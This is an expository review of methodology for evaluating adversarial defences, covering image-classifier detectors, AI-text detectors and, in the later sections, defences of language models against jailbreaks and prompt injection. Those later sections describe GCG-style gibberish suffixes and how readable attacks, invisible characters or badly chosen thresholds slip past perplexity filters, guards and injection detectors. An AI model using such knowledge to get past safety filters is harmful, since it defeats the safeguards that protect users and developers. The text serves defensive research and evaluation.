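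A software library can also make users choose a value by providing no default. The ARES function *bit depth reduction* cannot run until the user supplies the number of steps. The user still needs to know where the thresholds between levels fall. With four steps, the function computes evenly spaced values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If it uses these as the thresholds, they differ from those of Xu and colleagues' 2-bit squeezer, which also has four levels but sets its thresholds at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83.

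One advantage of defaults is that anyone can look them up, so a paper specifies its settings completely if it names the library, its version and every setting that the team changed. If it reports only "feature squeezing", readers have to guess whether the team used 2, 16 or 256 levels.

### Giving every defence the same settings

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. The platform re-implements many attacks and defences so that researchers can compare them. Its rebuild of one defence went wrong even though the original paper stated the settings.

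Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, lists three differences between DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training and the original in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. DEEPSEC mixed clean examples into the training data instead of using only adversarial ones, used a small network although the method requires a large one, and stopped after 20 epochs on MNIST instead of 83. DEEPSEC then ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD adversarial training, contradicting earlier results.

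In reply to Carlini's bug report, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), a DEEPSEC developer admitted that the team had mixed in clean images by mistake. The developer promised to correct the mistake but argued that it should not weaken the defence. The team had chosen the network size and number of epochs deliberately, giving every defence the same network and training settings because it thought comparing defences with different ones was unfair.

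Carlini answered that a version with a small network is not the published defence, because the original paper presents the need for a larger network as one of its main contributions. Aleksander Madry, one of that paper's authors, added that mixing in clean images does make networks less robust. He accepted that a fixed network and training time could allow a fair comparison, but only if the researchers retune the defence's other settings, such as the strength of the PGD attack used in training. Values chosen for a large network and long training may not suit a smaller network trained for less time.

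Madry seems right that a shared network and training time can show which method works best with limited resources only if each method gets settings that suit those resources. DEEPSEC's result does not support a conclusion about the defence as published. It also does not show which of the three differences caused the poor ranking, because nobody in the exchange tested them separately.

Mahmood and colleagues also used the same base network for most defences. One exception was error-correcting codes, for which they kept the designers' smaller networks because each one predicts only part of a code word and needs less capacity. They tuned the defences less evenly. They ran a search over 100 combinations of settings for feature distillation, but kept the two published settings for ensemble diversity on both datasets.

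### Checking a rebuild against existing code

DEEPSEC's attacks had problems too, and a weak attack makes every defence look better. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, but Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same model. For PGD, DEEPSEC reported 82.4%, whereas earlier work had reached 100%.

Chance cannot explain the FGSM difference. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average. With that much variation, two attacks that each ran once would need to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but DEEPSEC reported no measure of variation.

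DEEPSEC also selected images in a way that reversed a comparison between two attacks. It made adversarial examples against an undefended model and tested the defended models only on those that had fooled it. Against PGD adversarial training, one attack had a success rate of 39% and a stronger, iterated version had 16.3%, but the first rate came from 134 images and the second from 1,000. The weaker attack therefore fooled the defended model about 52 times and the stronger one 163 times.

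Reusing attacks from an undefended model also cannot reveal how a defence's settings affect an attacker who targets the defence itself. In the discussion of another bug report, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the DEEPSEC developer pointed out that the paper openly assumes an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The developer also argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Carlini replied that the paper should then limit its conclusions to reused attacks, and reported that a conference speaker had already cited it as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting.

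Carlini examined four of DEEPSEC's attacks and one of its defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. The five were not a random sample, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole platform. Correct open-source versions of all five already existed in the CleverHans software library. Carlini recommends rewriting a defence or attack from scratch, because this can expose mistakes in the original, and then comparing the new version with existing code. For FGSM, running both versions on the same model and images would have revealed the gap between 30% and 66% before publication.

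## How can defences that reject inputs be compared fairly?

Suppose two detectors, A and B, protect the same image classifier. When each rejects 1% of clean images, A catches 60% of adversarial examples and B catches 40%. When each rejects 10%, A catches 70% and B catches 90%. If a paper reports only one of these settings, that setting determines which detector looks better, even though the figures are accurate.

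Researchers have proposed several scoring rules for comparing defences that reject inputs. Each rule specifies some of the choices and leaves others to the person running the test.

### Fixing the false positive rate

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining a detector cut successful attacks on two web-browsing agents to 0%, but the false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one agent and 76.7% on the other. The simplest way to compare detectors fairly is to set them all to the same false positive rate.

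Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call their version SR@N, the attack success rate at a false positive rate of N%:

SR@N = attacked images that get the attacker's chosen label and pass the detector / all attacked images.

SR@5 treats the classifier and detector as one system, so a score of 94% could mean that every image fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none. Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@5 because many earlier defences were set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, and SR@50 as an extreme case in which the defence rejects half of them.

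If every attack in the opening example fools the classifier, SR@1 is 40% against A and 60% against B, while SR@10 is 30% and 10%. Which defence looks better therefore depends on N, which someone still has to choose. If both detection rates rise in a straight line between the two settings, they are equal at a false positive rate of about 5.5%. At the usual 5%, A would detect only slightly more attacks than B, 64% compared with 62%.

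*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) avoids relying on one value by reporting results at ten false positive rates, from 5% to 50%. Its score, system robust accuracy, covers images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack:

system robust accuracy = 1 − P(misclassified) × P(accepted, given misclassified).

If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of these images and the detector accepts a quarter of those, the attack succeeds on 20% of the images and system robust accuracy is 80%. A paper that reported only the 25% acceptance rate would omit how often the attack fails against the classifier alone.

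*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) criticises error rates whose denominator is a small group of inputs. In the test it studies, a "false positive" is a non-robust input that the test approves as robust. If only 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are not robust, one more wrong approval raises the false positive rate by 5 percentage points. It raises the share of all inputs that are both non-robust and approved by only 0.1 points, and the paper favours controlling that share instead. The same reasoning favours system robust accuracy over the acceptance rate among successful attacks, which is unstable when few attacks succeed. An ordinary detector's false positive rate is less affected because its denominator is the number of clean images, which are plentiful.

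Even at a fixed false positive rate, precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) depends on the proportion of attacks among all inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate and reports precision on a test set that is half adversarial. Precision at the same threshold would be much lower where attacks are rare.

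A fair comparison also depends on the attack. *Learning to Verify* (2026) sets its detector's false positive rate to 5% and attacks each competing detector using that detector's own score. Reusing attacks designed for one detector would make all the others look more robust than they are.

### Fixing the share of correct answers that the defence accepts

A detector may reject some clean images that the classifier would have mislabelled, and rejecting those does little harm. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) therefore sets the threshold so that the defence accepts 99% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

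Their method, CCAT, trains a network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on adversarial examples. The defence then rejects any image whose confidence (its highest class probability) is below a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues call correctly classified clean images "positives", so their "false positive rate" is the share of adversarial examples that the defence accepts, not the share of clean images it rejects.

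Their main score is confidence-thresholded robust error:

RErr(τ) = images with an accepted, misclassified version within the budget / images with any accepted version within the budget.

Suppose the attacker can find an accepted version of 950 out of 1,000 images, and for 380 of those can find a version that is both accepted and misclassified. The robust error is 380/950, or 40%. With τ = 0 the defence accepts everything, so the formula gives ordinary robust error.

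This score counts the classifier's own mistakes as well as successful attacks. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the score was 62.7%, while 47.6% of adversarial examples got through at the same threshold.

Stutz and colleagues also count an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best single attack gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but all the attacks together gave 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Scoring only the best single attack would have increased CCAT's lead from 17 points to 28.

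Defences that follow the 99% rule can still reject different numbers of images. On CIFAR-10, the option to reject images cut CCAT's clean error from 10.1% to 6.7% and an adversarially trained model's from 16.6% to 15.5%. These figures imply that CCAT rejected about 4.6% of all clean images and the other model about 2.3%. CCAT had misclassified most of the extra images it rejected, but anyone reviewing rejected images by hand would have about twice as many to check with CCAT.

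*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rule with a 95% target. It reports accuracy on the accepted images when the defence rejects at most 5% of correctly classified ones. For accuracy under attack, the main text does not specify whether the 5% refers to clean or attacked images. The difference matters to anyone repeating the test, because a real defender could set a threshold only on images available in advance.

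Accuracy on accepted images can also be high even when a defence rejects almost every image. In one of their experiments, an ordinary classifier classified 0.22% of attacked images correctly. With an idealised rejection score that used the true labels, its accuracy on accepted images was 100%, so the defence must have rejected at least 99.78% of the attacked images.

That idealised score is "true confidence", the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Pang and colleagues combine it with ordinary confidence, the highest probability given to any class. For images with confidence above 1/2, true confidence is also above 1/2 if the prediction is right, but below 1/2 if it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to 1. The two scores together therefore perfectly separate right predictions from wrong ones among these images.

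A deployed system doesn't know the correct class, so the team trains a second output, A(x), to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence. Multiplying A(x) by confidence gives "rectified confidence". The separation still holds if A(x) is within ξ/2 of the right value and confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ). With ξ = 0.5, for example, A(x) may be off by 0.25 and confidence must exceed 2/3. For an image with confidence 0.8:

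- If the prediction is right, the ideal ratio is 1, so A(x) is at least 0.75 and rectified confidence is at least 0.6.
- If the prediction is wrong, the ideal ratio is at most 0.25, so A(x) is at most 0.5 and rectified confidence is at most 0.4.

The guarantee covers only some inputs, about half of the adversarial examples in one experiment, and nobody can check the size of the error on a new image. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that using two thresholds together makes it hard to control the share of correct answers that are accepted. They use rectified confidence alone in their comparisons with other defences.

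### Charging for each rejection

Outside security, a common approach is to give every rejection a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, with c below 0.5. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to reject when the highest class probability is below 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the system rejects anything below 90% confidence. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which an attacker can distort.

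Scores for adversarial defences usually penalise rejecting clean images but not altered ones. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this rewards defences for rejecting slightly altered images that they could have classified correctly. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to intervene. The objection is weaker for systems such as face-recognition door locks, whose owners may want tampered images rejected.

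One proposal is to penalise each rejection according to the size r of the change to the image, relative to the budget ε. The step loss is 1 for rejecting a change of up to α₀ε and 0 for rejecting a larger one. The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls smoothly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget. The total robust loss averages the worst loss that the attacker can cause on each image. An accepted misclassification has a loss of 1, and a rejection has the step or ramp loss for the size of the change.

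Take a budget of 0.3 and an image for which the smallest rejected change is 0.06, a fifth of the budget. The defence never accepts a misclassified version. The loss for this image is:

- 0 under the step loss with α₀ = 0.1, which charges only for changes up to 0.03
- 1 under the step loss with α₀ = 0.25, which charges for changes up to 0.075
- 0.8² = 0.64 under the ramp loss with t = 2
- 0.8⁴ = 0.41 under the ramp loss with t = 4.

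The choice of loss changed the ranking in the team's own experiments. The table gives total robust loss (lower is better) on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. CPR, the team's defence, searches a small area around each image and rejects the image if the predicted class changes. All three defences used settings meant to reject about 1% of correctly classified clean images.

| Defence | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | Step, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 4 |
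|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| CPR with adversarial training | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.059 |

CCAT's loss rises from 0.168 to 1.000 when rejecting changes of up to a tenth of the budget is penalised. CPR ranks first under four of the five losses but second under the ramp loss with t = 2, which still gives a penalty of 0.25 for rejecting a change of half the budget. A team could choose the loss that favours its defence after seeing the results, so a fair comparison has to fix the loss in advance or report several.

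A scoring rule cannot make up for a weak attack. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT led ordinary adversarial training by 17 points. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found that CCAT had a slightly higher loss than ordinary adversarial training (0.547 against 0.539), even when rejecting altered images carried no penalty. The thresholds and formulas also differ, but the later team attributes CCAT's poorer results to the stronger attacks it used.

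### Reporting the whole curve

The same team recommends publishing a curve from which readers can calculate the loss that suits them. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives s(α), the share of images on which the defence fails. It fails on an image if it misclassifies or rejects any change up to αε, or if it misclassifies any larger change up to ε without rejecting it. At α = 1 this is ordinary robust error, with no credit for rejection. At α = 0 rejection counts as a failure only when the image is clean.

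The step loss uses one point on the curve, s(α₀). The ramp loss uses a weighted average of the curve, ∫ s(α) · t(1 − α)^(t−1) dα, which gives most weight to small changes. Each curve describes a defence at only one rejection threshold, so a complete comparison would need a curve for each threshold of interest.

The more familiar receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve varies the threshold and plots detection rate against false positive rate. Plotting A and B this way would show that their curves cross. Such crossings also occur outside adversarial testing. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) ranks a classifier's predictions by two measures of reliability and plots accuracy as the system rejects more of them. The areas under the two curves are 0.9968 and 0.9961, but which measure is better depends on the rejection rate. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and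 Generative Forests* (2026) finds the same kind of crossing on one of its datasets and counts wins separately at each rejection rate.

Many papers summarise the ROC curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports AUC along with measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy. AUC needs no threshold, but it also reflects performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Stutz and colleagues leave it out for this reason, since rejecting many correctly classified images is unacceptable in practice. In *Learning to Verify*, the detector has an AUC of 81.66% under an adaptive PGD attack, yet 53.80% of the attacks get past it.

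AUC can also rank defences differently from accuracy on accepted images. Pang and colleagues added their rejection score to CCAT and to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and attacked both on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. TRADES had the higher AUC, 0.748 against 0.688, but CCAT had the higher accuracy on accepted images, 48.02% against 38.06%. AUC here measures how well the score separates right from wrong answers, so a classifier with few right answers can still have a high AUC.

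### Checking a detector against the best classifiers

All these rules compare detectors with one another, so they cannot show whether a whole group of results is implausibly good. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides an outside check by proving that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

The proof treats a defence as robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε. Suppose a defence achieves this on 90% of images. Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust on at least 90% of images within distance ε/2:

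1. Run the defence on the possibly altered image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for an accepted image within ε/2 of the altered one, and output that image's label.

This works because the attacker has moved the original image by at most ε/2 and the search moves it by at most another ε/2, so every candidate is within ε of the original. Within that distance, the defence correctly labels every image it accepts. The search always finds an accepted image, because the original is within ε/2 of the attacked image and the defence accepts it. The argument resembles one for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

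The second step makes the classifier impractical. With ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4 brightness levels in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, or about 9³⁰⁷² candidates. Gradient methods can search part of this space, but a neural network is too complicated a function for them to guarantee finding an accepted image.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 gives a detector robust within ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, and checking for such a neighbour again requires an exhaustive search. CPR is a practical method similar to this detector, but it uses a much smaller radius and an approximate search.

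The first result gives readers a plausibility check. They can convert a detector's published rates into a minimum robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + missed attacks + clean error).

A detector's error rates imply a minimum robust accuracy for a classifier at half the attack budget, which can be compared with the best known classifier at that smaller budget. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had 5% clean error, missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean images, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10% at half the budget. The detector's results therefore implied a large breakthrough in classification, which its designers had not claimed.

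Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier better than the best available. Some gaps were large, such as 75% against 30%, but the smallest was 7% against 5%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, so their figures for missed attacks were probably too low. The check cannot be applied to a paper that reports only AUC, which is another reason to publish pairs of error rates.

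A claim that fails the check may still be true, because the constructed classifier uses enormous computing power and such classifiers might be more robust than practical ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely because existing evidence suggests that training data limits robustness, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a claim is true. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, with an implied 66% against 79% for the best classifier, although an adaptive attack had already exposed its weaknesses.

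Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also finds that making the underlying classifier more robust improves its detector, as the link between classification and detection would suggest.

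### Twelve detectors of AI-written text

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, compared 12 detectors of AI-written text at a common false positive rate. They used more than six million passages, covering 11 language models, eight kinds of writing and 11 ways of disguising the text. For each detector, they searched for the threshold at which it flags 5% of human-written texts, then measured the share of AI-written texts it flags at that threshold.

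The detectors' false positive rates differed widely at the thresholds users might otherwise choose. At 0.5, four of the 12 detectors flagged more than 10% of human-written texts: GLTR (99.3%), LLMDet (96.0%), FastDetectGPT (23.2%) and a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers (15.8%). Binoculars and GPTZero flagged 0.00%. Comparing the detectors at 0.5 would mostly have measured how each designer scaled the score.

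The ranking still depends on the chosen false positive rate. At 5%, a commercial detector called Originality caught 85.0% of undisguised AI-written texts and Binoculars caught 79.6%. However, Originality could not reach a rate below 0.62%, so a university that could tolerate only one false accusation in 1,000 essays would have to rule it out. Binoculars still performed well at very low rates.

One threshold also does not suit every kind of writing. The detector RADAR needed a threshold of 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews to flag 5% of human-written texts. At these thresholds, it caught 88.5% of AI-written recipes but only 14.1% of AI-written reviews. Anyone using RADAR on mixed text would need to know the type of each passage before choosing a threshold.

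A high detection rate under attack can mislead too. Inserting invisible characters between letters raised one detector's score from 59.1% to 99.9%. Dugan and colleagues note that these characters seem to make detectors give every text the same label, so the detector would probably also flag human-written text containing them. A fair test needs to measure the false positive rate on human-written texts altered in the same way.

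Dugan and colleagues report that ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, could not get below a false positive rate of 16.9%, but their list of default thresholds gives it a rate of 1.42% at a threshold of 0.5. The two rates cannot both be correct for the same score on the same texts. ZeroGPT's score measures how human a text seems, whereas the benchmark flags high scores as AI-written, so one of the two calculations may have used the score the wrong way round.

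## Do defences for language models leave the same choices open?

Designers of defences for language models also have to choose thresholds, and they face some choices that don't arise with image classifiers. These defences mostly deal with two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

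### Rejecting improbable text

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated jailbreak from 2023, adds a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model gives a low probability. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. To rebuild a filter, a team needs to know which model computes the probabilities, how much text each average covers and where the threshold lies.

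*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) sets the rejection threshold for its perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests written in plain English. A second version of the filter splits each prompt into windows of 10 tokens and rejects the prompt if any window exceeds the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench.

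This rule guarantees that the filter accepts every AdvBench prompt, but nobody needs to let those requests through. Across five language models, the plain filter wrongly rejected between 2.7% and 11.1% of ordinary instructions, averaging 6.3%. The windowed filter wrongly rejected between 2.5% and 16.2%, averaging 8.9%. Both versions caught at least 99% of standard GCG attacks.

The window length mattered against attacks designed to keep perplexity low. A window of 10 tokens worked best on average, and with it the filter missed between 17% and 32% of attacks, depending on the length of the attack. If the team chose 10 for that reason, it used the test attacks to set the filter. The paper's formula for the filter is correct, but one of its perplexity formulas omits the division by the number of tokens. A filter that used that formula would mostly reject long prompts.

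Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, computed perplexity over the whole prompt with GPT-2, a small older model. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F2 score, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 · caught / (5 · caught + 4 · missed + false alarms).

The best threshold was 997. On machine-generated attacks, F2 was 91.6% at a threshold of 1,000 and 87.0% at 400. These scores limit how high the false positive rate could have been. The test set held 359 such attacks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts. If the filter caught all 359 attacks at a threshold of 400, an F2 of 87.0% implies that it also flagged 268 ordinary prompts, or about 1% of them. If it missed any attacks, it must have flagged fewer ordinary prompts. At a threshold of 1,000, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of at most 0.6%.

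Because attacks make up less than 1% of the data, a 1% rate still means about three false alarms for every four attacks caught. The best threshold for F2 also depends on that share, so the same rule would probably give a higher threshold where attacks are rarer. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that perplexity alone was not enough and trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which raised F2 to 99.1%. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, whose perplexity is similar to that of ordinary text.

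*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later confirmed this limit, reporting that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual suspicious tokens, so it doesn't need a fixed window length, but it still needs a rule for deciding when a token is suspicious.

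Perplexity thresholds do not transfer between models. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that attack papers usually compute perplexity with the model under attack, while defence papers more often use one strong model throughout. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different models are not comparable, and proposes a shared measure based on counts of short word sequences. A threshold of 997 set with GPT-2 is therefore meaningful only for perplexities computed with GPT-2.

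### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on the fragility of GCG's strings, which usually stop working when a few characters change. Their defence has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Collect the model's reply to each copy, and have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. If more than a share γ of the replies are jailbreaks, return one of them at random. Otherwise, return one of the other replies.

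The default γ is 1/2, so the words "more than" matter when N is even and the vote can tie. Suppose each altered copy independently has a 30% chance of producing a jailbreak. With two copies, the attack succeeds only if both do, which happens 9% of the time. If a reimplementation counted a tie as a jailbreak, the attack would succeed 51% of the time. With ten copies, the attack would succeed 5% of the time under the original rule and 15% if ties counted as jailbreaks.

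How the defence changes characters also matters. With N = 2 and q = 10%, GCG's success rate against Vicuna, an open model, fell from 98% to 13.9% when the defence replaced scattered characters, to 19.1% when it inserted new ones, and to 39.8% when it replaced one continuous block. Replacing scattered characters in more than six copies brought the rate below 1%. The changes also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With q = 5% and N = 20, two models' accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell by about six percentage points.

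For several figures, including the main comparison of attacks, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and reported the best combination. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, though probably not by much for GCG, since several settings gave attack success rates below 1%.

The choice of judge is a bigger problem. For GCG, the judge was a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any reply without one counted as a jailbreak. The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier, for another attack and GPT-4 for two more. The judge is part of the defence because its outputs are the votes, so the team in effect tested different defences against different attacks. A deployed system could not switch judges to suit the attack, just as AmI could not change β.

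The phrase list also distorts the measured effect of q. When q was large, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contains no listed refusal phrase, and with few copies the measured success rate rose as q increased.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant that loses less accuracy. It sets γ to (N − 1)/N, so the vote counts as a jailbreak only if all N replies are jailbreaks. Otherwise, the variant returns the model's reply to the original prompt. As described, this gives almost no protection against GCG, because the altered copies usually produce safe replies and the defence would then return the reply to the attack prompt. Robey and colleagues report protection similar to the standard version's, so they presumably used a further check in their experiments that they did not describe.

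*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with changes that preserve meaning, and trains a small network to choose among them. It reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance. To reproduce this defence, researchers need the list of transformations and the trained network instead of q.

### What a cut-off of 0.5 means

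A guard classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a prompt or reply is unsafe. Many guards are language models that output "safe" or "unsafe". If a guard's raw scores for the two words are a and b, the probability of "unsafe" is eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). A cut-off of 0.5 therefore chooses the word with the higher score.

That probability is often unreliable. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. They grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Depending on the guard, the average gap was 14.4 to 28.5 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 to 28.0 for replies. Several guards gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. WildGuard's gap on prompts ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points across datasets.

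Temperature scaling, one of the remedies they tested, divides both raw scores by the same number. This makes the probabilities more realistic but doesn't change any decision made at a cut-off of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.9 it can change many, so a paper that uses such a cut-off has to state whether the scores were rescaled.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested the default threshold of 0.5 on 15 prompt-injection detectors that screen the results of an AI agent's actions, such as a calendar entry or a database record. Liu obtained harmless results by replaying the correct actions from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present. False positive rates at 0.5 ranged from 0% to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from 0% to 93.1% on τ-bench. The table shows five of the detectors, with detection rates at a threshold that gives 1% false positives.

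| Detector | False positives at 0.5, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked at 0.5, AgentDojo | Detection at 1% false positives, AgentDojo | False positives at 0.5, τ-bench | Detection at 1% false positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
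| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% |

A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results, so the share of blocked tasks is higher than the false positive rate. PIGuard caught about three quarters of AgentDojo injections at its default threshold, but 2.1% when the threshold was set to give 1% false positives. Liu chose each threshold for 1% false positives on the same harmless results used in the test, which slightly favours the detectors. Liu also used only fixed attacks, so detection rates against an adaptive attacker would be lower.

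The format of the input can matter as much as the cut-off. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records lowered PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at a cut-off of 0.5, with almost no change in detection. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" lowered its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%, so the cut-off alone is not enough to reproduce Sheltron's results.

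### One rule, five thresholds

A stated rule for choosing a threshold doesn't always produce a stable value. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed. Each time, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a validation set (F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms). The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet F1 on the test set varied by only about 0.002.

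A likely explanation is that nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changed few decisions on ordinary test data. The threshold matters more for inputs with intermediate scores. A copied threshold might therefore reproduce the published F1 but not the false positive rate on harder inputs.

The benchmark includes 872 harmless prompts from public sources that discuss security or resemble attacks. Detectors with an F1 above 0.98 wrongly flagged about a third of them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on three types of detector, and no threshold gave any detector both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts.

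Document length also matters for some detectors, which split a document into windows and flag it if any window exceeds the threshold. If each of N windows has an independent false positive rate p, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% per document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate per window of about 1 in 40,000. Real windows overlap or resemble each other, so the increase is smaller, but a threshold set on short emails can still produce too many false positives on long reports. The same applies to Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter.

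Papers increasingly fix the false positive rate, as RAID did for detectors of AI-written text. *PVDetector* (2026) sets the thresholds of its own detector and its competitors so that each flags at most 1% of 100 harmless queries. Even if only one query is flagged, a sample this small leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the true false positive rate is above 3%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) chooses thresholds on validation data, keeps them fixed for every test and separately reports detection at low false positive rates. The models that ranked best on measures that don't use a threshold were not always best at those low rates.

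### Settings outside the defence

With language models, the test itself has settings that can change the result. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2026, first released in March 2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful prompts against Llama 3.1 8B and varied small details of the set-up. These included the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

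| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template instead | 85% |
| A standard library's token filter instead | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights instead | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain most of the differences between the first five rows, but not the 30-point effect of the system prompt. Beyer and colleagues also report a 14-point drop for 8-bit weights, but this compares 71% with 85% and so includes the change of template, while the weights alone account for six points.

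Llama 2 produces an invisible white-space token at the start of every reply. In another experiment, GCG succeeded on 91% of prompts when the attack code allowed for this token and on 63% when it didn't. A team that overlooked the token while testing a defence could credit the defence with protection that came from a fault in the attack.

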